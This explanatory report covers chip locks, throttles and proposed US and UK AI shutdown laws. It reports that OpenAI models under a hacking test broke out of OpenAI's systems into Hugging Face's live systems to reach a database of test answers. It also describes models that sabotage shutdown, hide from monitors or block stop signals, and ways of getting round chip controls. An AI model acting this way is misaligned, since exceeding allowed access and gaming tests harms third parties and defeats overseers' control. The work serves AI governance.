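Anyone who gets past the firmware check can use the whole chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch would replace this single point of failure with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip, each needing its own licence. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data, which stops working when the block's allowance runs out. Disabling one block would gain an attacker almost nothing, because faults elsewhere would still ruin the computation. The attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

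The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design work is probably a bigger problem. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into an already crowded chip layout, and a faulty block could disable a chip that its owner was entitled to use.

Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has a billion dollars and expert staff but no state backing, and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so the locks have to make tampering either more expensive than that or too unreliable to be worthwhile. His more ambitious aim is for the locks to withstand a state that attacks the chips openly. A state might know of unpublished weaknesses in standard cryptography, so he proposes mixing several kinds of block, including one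 that uses no cryptography.

Ansari rates the embedded off-switch as a plausible idea with no working prototype. Engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but a leading chip designer would still have to integrate them into a real product. Someone would also have to build the channel that carries one-time numbers out and licences in. Each exchange would send out about 10 kilobytes, which may worry operators who keep a data centre off the internet so that no data can leave.

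### FlexHEG: rules about what a chip computes

A simple licence covers a chip, whoever is using it. To stop Anthropic, for example, a regulator would have to refuse licences to the cloud companies that supply its compute, such as Amazon. Amazon could then move Anthropic's work to chips that still had licences. The regulator would have to stop those chips too, which would also stop the work of many other customers.

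Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would apply the rules to the computation itself. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed certified firmware that checks work on the chip against rules agreed by several parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a design with two main parts. An extra "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to all the data and instructions that pass through. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could allow small computations without a licence but require one for any training run above a certain size. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so, which would let the authorities revise the rules.

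If someone tries to open the enclosure, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The separation makes sense for bargaining as well as security, because an authority cannot offer to restore a chip it has destroyed.

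FlexHEG is meant to withstand highly motivated states that possess the chips. It is also meant for states that distrust each other, so the design would be open to inspection and each side could look for hidden back doors. However, it could not detect what people do with the results. The guarantee processor would register much the same activity whether a user searches a computer system for flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

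Nobody yet knows what FlexHEG would cost. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a rough guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support. On a $10 billion data centre, those increases would range from $100 million to $2 billion.

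The enclosure is probably the hardest part. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and must shed the heat without leaving a gap in the seal. False alarms are also a problem. If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would still have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose about 1% of the cluster each year.

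Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. That now looks unrealistic for the full design, which Ansari also places in the research stage. The enclosure and the software for checking complex rules still need years of work, and nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all traffic through the guarantee processor would slow the chip. A weaker version could come sooner, perhaps using a modified network card as the guarantee processor and locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

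Ansari thinks FlexHEG is easier to seal than the embedded off-switch but depends more on a single component. The two are compatible, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as a possible extra protection for his security blocks. A chip with both would make sense if governments needed a control that could withstand a hostile state, but it couldn't be built until both designs were finished.

### Stolen keys and physical tampering

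An attacker who steals the authority's private key can sign an unlimited number of valid licences without having to break any chips. The firmware design has a second key to protect, which the manufacturer uses to approve firmware. Anyone who holds that key could approve a version without the licence check.

Recovering from a key theft would be easier with the firmware design, because the manufacturer could replace the authority's public key with a firmware update, although owners who liked having free licences would not install it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it after the chip leaves the factory, so a thief could unlock the affected chips for as long as they work. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and sharing custody of the keys so that no single theft is enough.

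Losing the key is also dangerous. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could renew the licences and the chips would stop working permanently. The authority therefore needs backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

Tampering with the chip itself is harder to assess because how secure a chip must be depends on who is attacking it. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break into it, tamper-resistant if some attackers cannot afford to break into it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly see that someone has tried. Existing commercial chips are far from tamper-proof, and CNAS warns that their security features are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

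Ansari argues that AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That seems right for a cloud company in the United States, which must admit inspectors and could face prosecution. Tamper evidence would not work against a government that seizes a data centre, expels the inspectors and doesn't care who knows. Petrie and Aarne accept that it can be enough to verify claims about past work, but they think a binding promise about future use requires a chip that disables itself. Built-in off-switches are therefore closer to ready for owners the law can already reach than for hostile states, against which an authority has few other tools.

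An imperfect lock could still be useful, since one that failed on a fifth of smuggled chips would disable the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware locks, in addition to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

### The chips already in use

Even a perfect design would at first cover almost none of the world's AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A manufacturer that started work today would therefore finish the transition in 3.7 to 7.9 years, between 2030 and 2034.

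When AI compute grows fast, chips without locks soon become a small share of the total, but any delay in introducing locks lets many more of them accumulate. If every new chip had a lock from tomorrow and world AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips without locks would provide about 30% of total compute after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three, even if nobody retired any. But if manufacturers needed three years to prepare the new design, unlocked compute would grow to about 36 times its current level before the first locked chip went on sale. If growth then slowed, the share of unlocked chips would also take longer to shrink.

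These estimates concern the most advanced models. An old chip that can no longer compete in training can still run a finished model, possibly for years. Proposals for a worldwide halt therefore cannot rely on chip licences alone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" that combines offline licences and built-in computing limits with chip registries, export controls and limits on production. They acknowledge that the hardware mechanisms in particular may not be ready to deploy.

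Of the three designs, only a firmware update could put a licence on existing chips without touching the hardware, but the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could make the update compulsory, or that owners who refuse it could lose their warranty or their easy access to future chips. Those measures would probably work on large cloud companies, which buy new chips every year, but smugglers have no warranty to lose and no reason to install the update.

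## Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

An authority may be more willing to slow chips than to stop them, which is why the throttle was the stronger threat in the earlier bargaining example. This is in large part because it worries about harming other users. A data centre may run hospital records and payroll software alongside the model that worries a regulator, and all of these would keep running slowly under a throttle but stop in a shutdown.

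A throttle also seems to suit an authority that isn't sure anything is wrong, but only if slow service is much better for users than no service. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI agent is attacking other computers. A real attack would do 500 units of damage an hour, and shutting down the chips would do 100 units of harm an hour to innocent users. The expected benefit of a shutdown is only 50 an hour, so the regulator leaves the chips on. Halving their speed would prevent about half the damage, for an expected benefit of about 25 an hour. This is worthwhile only if innocent users lose less than 25 an hour, a quarter of what they would lose in a shutdown, perhaps because they can do urgent work first and postpone the rest. Slow service is probably much better than none for payroll, but less so for a system that has to respond within milliseconds.

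Slowing a model also gives people time to investigate. An attack that takes 10 minutes at full speed takes 50 minutes at a fifth of that speed, which is longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's emergency procedure gives staff to identify a false alarm. But a throttle does little against harm that needs little computing, because a short message that can do damage on its own would arrive only a few seconds later.

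### Limits set at the factory and limits set during use

A manufacturer can make a chip permanently slow. This limit works without any signal or decision after the sale, and it applies to everything the owner does with the chip. But its permanence makes it a poor bargaining tool, because the authority cannot tighten it in an emergency or lift it as a reward. The limit therefore gives the owner no reason to behave differently after buying the chip.

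A runtime throttle leaves the chip at full speed until somebody activates it. The authority can then offer, for example, to restore full speed in return for an inspection. But somebody has to decide when to activate it, and the instruction has to reach the chip.

Data centres already use one runtime throttle, the power limit. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H200 training a language model processed 34,107 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at 700 watts and about 8,900 at the lowest power setting, a drop of 74%. But the owner normally chooses the setting, so it doesn't restrain an owner who wants more speed. Ansari describes a possible next step, in which a manufacturer would add maximum values, set by a licence, to the counters the H100 already has for its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter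 a chip but the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

### The Princeton throttling study

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani of Princeton University present what they describe as the first concrete circuit designs for slowing AI while it runs. They wanted controls that software could not reach, because a capable AI model with broad access to its host computer might disable a software limit. They assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip itself.

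They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running calculations typical of three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested ten ways of restricting how data moves through the chip and chose four. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast store on the chip for data that may soon be needed again. One closes off part of the cache, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it can return data. The fourth restricts access to "shared memory", a set of smaller stores beside the processor cores.

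The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one-eighth of normal or, for the delay control, when the delay rises eightfold. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Control | Loss when processing a prompt | Loss when generating an answer | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not shown |
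| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | Up to 5,000 |

A chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long to do the same work. The controls would also be small. Even at 40 transistors per flip-flop, the largest would need about 430,000 transistors, roughly a thousandth of the 400 million that Petrie's embedded off-switch would add to a chip. This comparison understates the throttle's relative size, because the throttle's count leaves out the circuits for checking that an instruction to slow down is genuine.

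Each control switches in a single cycle, but its effect takes longer to stabilise. The cache-size control is the slowest, at 80,000 cycles (only about 57 microseconds at the A100's usual speed), because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until new data replaces it. Ma and Forzani could not measure the settling time of the cache delay in the same way, because much of the slowdown shows up only near the end of a calculation.

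They rejected some stronger controls because of their side effects. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network cut prompt processing by 87% and answer generation by 59%, but clock controls affect everything the chip is running. Turning off processor cores has the same drawback. In a test with six other programs, including scientific computing and graphics, it slowed nearly all of them along with the language model. The four chosen controls mostly spared these programs, though restricting shared memory badly slowed one physics simulation. This is encouraging for people running other software, although six programs are a small sample of what a cloud data centre runs.

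### Why prompts and answers respond to different controls

A language model can process the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. This makes the processor the bottleneck. If one piece of data arrives late, the chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits, so the delay has almost no effect on its speed. A smaller cache does slow the chip down, because it has to fetch the same data repeatedly.

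The model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads a large amount of data and does only a few calculations with each piece. Memory is therefore the bottleneck at this stage, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The chip reuses little from the cache, so shrinking the cache has almost no effect, but extra delay slows everything down. *AMMA* (2026) reports measurements on a real H100, which used more than 90% of its memory bandwidth but less than 5% of its processing power during attention, the step in which the model refers back to the preceding text.

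An authority could therefore slow the writing of answers without slowing the processing of prompts, or the reverse. Some operators already run the two stages on separate chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has served its models using units of 32 chips for prompts and units of 144 chips for answers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

The authority would need at least two of the four controls to slow both stages substantially. It may also have to change the mix as the workload changes, because a chip's work starts to resemble prompt processing when it generates answers for many users together. In the simulations, the cache delay worked best on batches smaller than roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens, and the other controls worked best on larger ones.

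### What the simulation leaves untested

Nobody has built these controls into a chip. Ma and Forzani simulated them only on the A100, though they expect similar results on newer processors, which still depend on caches and shared memory. Their simulations also covered only trained models in use. The cache-size control would probably slow training too, because training involves large batches, much as prompt processing does, but that is a guess.

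Cache delay, the control that works best on answers, could be weaker in long conversations. Ma and Forzani found that it slows attention much less than the rest of the calculation. This mattered little in their tests because attention took a small share of the running time, but those tests used at most 4,096 tokens of context. Attention takes longer as the text grows, and AI agents often work with far longer texts. If attention took up most of the running time, cache delay could become much less effective.

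The study also leaves open who would activate the throttle. Ma and Forzani suggest that the chip might detect dangerous behaviour, which would require much better methods for reading a model's internal workings. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed instruction. An owner or an AI model might block that message, as they might block a stop signal, so chips would probably have to slow down whenever their licences expired. A government could also order a company to slow the chips, which needs no new circuits but depends on the company's cooperation.

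### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In 2021, Nvidia shipped a runtime throttle to millions of consumers. People were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid computers to perform repetitive calculations, and gamers could not find cards to buy. In response, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about 50%, while games would still run at full speed. Nvidia would sell separate processors to miners.

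The first version of the limiter worked for less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia itself released a test version of the software without the complete limiter, which let some RTX 3060 owners mine at full speed. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the cards accepted the software because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and that the software had no expiry date. An expiry date would have limited the damage, which is one argument for licences that expire.

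Nvidia tightened the limiter on RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May and extended it to newly made cards in three other lines, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. It did not apply the limit to cards people had already bought.

This version lasted longer, but people gradually found ways around it. Independent developers recovered up to 70% of normal mining speed, and some miners used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022, about a year after the wider rollout, a mining company restored full speed on nearly all the affected cards, though two newer models remained limited. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* measured a rise from 77 to about 109 million calculations per second on an RTX 3080 Ti.

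By then the limiter mattered less. Mining with that card earned about $3.50 a day, so a buyer would have needed nearly a year to recover its price even at full speed. Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

It is hard to tell how many cards the limiter diverted to gamers. Nvidia put it in nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped from that generation, but said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. A year of reduced mining speed may have been useful during a shortage, even if the limiter eventually failed.

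This is a worrying precedent for AI throttles that have to recognise what a chip is doing. Ethereum mining was one well-known, repetitive calculation, and Nvidia controlled both the chip and its software, yet people with a modest financial incentive got around the limit. The Princeton controls would be harder to remove because they are part of the circuit. But if the authority relied on software to decide when to activate them, that software could fail as Nvidia's did.

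### The chips Nvidia slowed for export

The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which met the new rules. These chips calculated nearly as fast as the ones they replaced but exchanged data with each other more slowly. In the H800, the links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

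Slower links should make it harder to train a large model across many chips. DeepSeek nevertheless used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which was competitive with leading models when it came out. Its engineers planned the model around the H800's slow links. They gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards and arranged the model so that each token's data went to no more than four servers. The throttle still left less capacity for training, because each chip had to use part of its processing capacity to manage communication.

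DeepSeek's network could in theory connect 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. If so, limits on how many chips DeepSeek could get may have held it back more than the slower links did.

US officials tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover the H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much slower processor. Its peak speed is 296 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, so the limit barely slows AI models when they write answers.

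A simple formula shows why. A chip's speed on a task cannot exceed its peak processing speed, or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads, whichever is lower. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second and the H100 about 3.35. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck above about 74 operations per byte, compared with 590 for the H100. The table applies the formula, with speeds in trillions of operations per second.

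| Operations per byte | H100 ceiling | H20 ceiling | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 168 | 200 | 119% |
| 200 | 670 | 296 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |

The first row resembles answer generation and the last resembles prompt processing or training. The 19% advantage in the first row is close to Patel, Nishball and Xie's (2023) estimate that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts the H20's advantage at 20%, but only for particular workloads.

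IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. Together they equal about 218,000 H100s in processing speed, but about 1.7 million in memory bandwidth. The US government had restricted processing speed, which mattered most for training, just as demand for running finished models was growing. The H20 is slow but usable even for training. Gupta (2024) notes that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, said it had trained a language model on H20s.

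The H20's later history also shows that a permanently slowed chip needs willing buyers. By December 2025 the US government allowed only limited exports of H20s, and Chinese regulators had banned their import, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers. That month Semafor reported that the US Commerce Department would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's full processing speed.

### Offsetting a throttle with more chips

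If a throttle holds each chip to 25% of its normal speed, an owner who used 1,000 chips needs 4,000 to do the same work in the same time, assuming the work divides perfectly among the extra chips. If the larger cluster loses a fifth of its capacity to communication, the owner needs 5,000. In general, the number of chips rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (s × e), where s is the share of normal speed that remains and e is the efficiency of the larger cluster.

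Some work doesn't divide at all, because one step has to finish before the next can start. Let f be the share of the original running time that extra chips cannot shorten. If the throttle slows every part of the job equally, finishing on time requires (1 − f) ÷ (s − f) times as many chips. At s = 0.25, the requirement rises quickly:

| Share of the job that cannot be divided | Chips needed, relative to the original number |
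|---|---|
| None | 4 times |
| 5% | 4.75 times |
| 10% | 6 times |
| 20% | 16 times |
| 25% or more | No number is enough |

A company running separate copies of a finished model is close to the first row. With four times as many chips, it can serve as many customers as before, but each customer still waits longer for an answer. Using more chips for each answer shortens the wait only up to a point, because the chips must exchange data for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 has a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for each user over ordinary data-centre network links, and about 1,200 over links 18 times as fast. These figures suggest that slow links can limit response times even when an owner has plenty of chips.

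The extra chips also need electricity and space. A thousand chips at 700 watts each draw 0.7 megawatts, while 4,000 would draw up to 2.8 megawatts before cooling. But costs don't always rise in proportion to the number of chips, because slower chips are often cheaper. IFP estimates that a cluster of older H200s could match one built from Nvidia's newer B300s for about 50% more money, although it would need more than twice as many servers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds a wider gap between two earlier generations, with the same training target costing $8–14 million to reach on H100s and $19–32 million on the slower A100s.

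A large technology company may be able to afford enough extra chips to offset a throttle, but a start-up probably could not. Matching the processing speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. At IFP's price of $11,500 each, the chips would cost about $158 million, plus servers, networking and power. A throttle on each chip therefore restrains wealthy targets much better if the authority also limits how many chips they can get.

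A throttle's effect also depends on how many of the world's chips it covers. If one cloud provider slows a developer's 1,000 chips to 25%, the developer can make up the loss by renting 750 ordinary chips from another provider. If every chip in the world were slowed to 25%, there would be no ordinary chips to rent, and total capacity would fall by three quarters. But at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, new chips would make up for that loss in about 14 months, even if they were slowed to 25% too.

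## Laws that would let governments order an AI shutdown

Chip locks and built-in throttles are mostly years away, but a legislature could create a power to order shutdowns much sooner, because AI companies can already switch off their own models. The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have proposed a power to shut down data centres, but the government opposes it. The European Union already has a law that lets it take a model off its market.

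### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models exploited a series of security flaws, first in OpenAI's research systems and then in Hugging Face's live systems, and got into a database that held the answers to the test.

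The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to this break-in and to the June order against two Claude models, for which the Commerce Department had to use an export law. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Most of the text was therefore probably written before the break-in became public, which may be why it fits the incident so poorly.

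### Who would need a switch

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 83 days on 20,000 chips. The threshold is set in dollars, so if cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the law applied.

The operator must also offer such a system to outside customers and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a model released this March, because it earned nothing last year. The drafters may have meant a company's AI systems as a group. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the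 definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could fix the problem then.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access to the model
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the model down completely

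Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving customers could make the government's threat to shut down a model more credible, because officials have less reason to hesitate if a hospital, for example, can fall back on the previous year's version.

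Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, AI developers would operate the switch themselves. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would not get direct access to developers' servers or a universal switch of its own.

### From incident to order

Homeland Security could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these events would qualify:

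- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own model weights without permission.

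Only one of these incidents requires harm, so the government could often act before anyone was hurt, but only after an incident had happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, and the emergency order requires an actual incident. The government might therefore not have been able to use the bill in place of the June order against the Claude models. Lieu's office says the problem with those models was their skill at hacking, and skill at hacking is not a covered incident.

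The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This matters because the company's own staff operate the switch. Officials could easily see that a public chatbot had gone offline, but they would need much better access to establish that no copy was still running inside the company.

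A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is denied if there is no response. If the model earns $40 million a day, the company could lose $280 million in revenue in the week before it gets an answer. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and offers no compensation if the company wins.

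The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company that obeyed could not be sure it would ever be allowed to run its model again.

### Tests and unreleased models

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) "or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because developers should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test.

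Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models left OpenAI's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". There is also some doubt that the models pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

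It is also uncertain whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, and one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill would certainly not cover a company that kept all its models for its own use. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it presumably qualifies as a covered entity through the models it already sells, and the duty to maintain a switch applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model.

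Homeland Security could settle this point when it updated the definitions of covered companies and systems. It could not update the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for tests.

### How much a $20 million fine would hurt

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The table compares these fines with a company's average daily revenue.

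| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10% | 100% |
| $20 billion | $55 million | 4% | 37% |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | 2% | 20% |

Defiance would cost the smallest company the bill covers about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $36.5 billion a year would lose a fifth of its daily revenue. The leading developers are much closer to the bottom of the table than the top. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and it has presumably grown since.

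Compliance depends on how the fine compares with the gain from keeping the model running. Suppose the $36.5 billion company earns 40% of its revenue from the model and spends half of that on running it. It would then gain $20 million a day by defying the order, which equals the maximum fine. If the company thinks Homeland Security might settle for less, the fine alone would not deter it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue and the same proportions would gain about $270,000 a day, so the maximum fine would be 73 times its gain.

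A large American developer would still almost certainly obey. Homeland Security could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to order compliance, and executives who ignored the judge would face much worse than a fine. Refusing to comply would also alarm investors and business customers. The fine itself would add little pressure, and a penalty set as a percentage of revenue would work better against the companies with the most capable models.

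In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, which looks unlikely. The bill may do better if he reintroduces it next year. Democrats will then control the House, and on 18 November they elected Lieu chair of their House caucus.

### The British proposal for last-resort powers

The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will regulate data centres as essential services for the first time. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. A large cluster uses about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 chip, so 1 megawatt supports only about 800 chips. Any data centre that could train or serve a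 leading model would therefore be well above that threshold.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version of the shutdown power, with sponsors from several parties. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) placed duties only on data centres. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then put forward a revised version in the House of Lords. The revision also covers companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). This is an improvement because a minister could then direct a company to stop one model without closing a data centre that serves many other customers.

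The Lords version would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. Unlike the American bill, the amendment would apply when people misuse a model as well as when the model acts on its own. But because it requires a breach or failure of computer systems, it would not cover a model that helped someone design a biological weapon.

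This requirement also weakens one argument for the amendment. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, says in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But under the proposed definition, a training run would not be an emergency until it had helped to compromise another system.

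The preparations are more thorough than in the American bill. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister secure communication channels, and hold regular emergency exercises. The American bill requires the technical ability to shut down but no rehearsals, so a company might not discover until an emergency that its procedure doesn't work.

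Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If the minister reasonably believed that someone was committing this offence or was about to, the government could close the premises or turn off the systems itself. The British version would therefore not depend entirely on the operator's cooperation, although officials would still need to get into the building and know what to disconnect.

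The amendment also makes it clearer how a shutdown could end. Before resuming, the company would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. If the government had stepped in directly, the company could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days.

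However, the amendment provides only that regulations "may" create the powers, so a government that disliked the idea could accept the amendment and never write the regulations.

### Why the British government refused

The government rejected the proposal on 11 September 2026, ten days after peers debated it. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), a spokesperson said "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson also said companies are responsible for the safety of their products. Officials said they were considering more targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

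The amendment's supporters mostly argue that the government should be able to act when a model in a British data centre is attacking British systems. Lord Clement-Jones says that ministers lack a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown even then. The government did not address this in its statement. It is right that a British switch could not stop AI worldwide, but that is a poor reason for ministers to lack the power to close a data centre in Britain.

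The government has been more flexible about reporting. In February 2026 a minister opposed an earlier amendment that would have singled out AI in the incident-reporting rules, calling the bill "technology-agnostic rather than focused on particular areas of risk", according to the parliamentary record reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. By October the government had changed its position. It announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and that its experts were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

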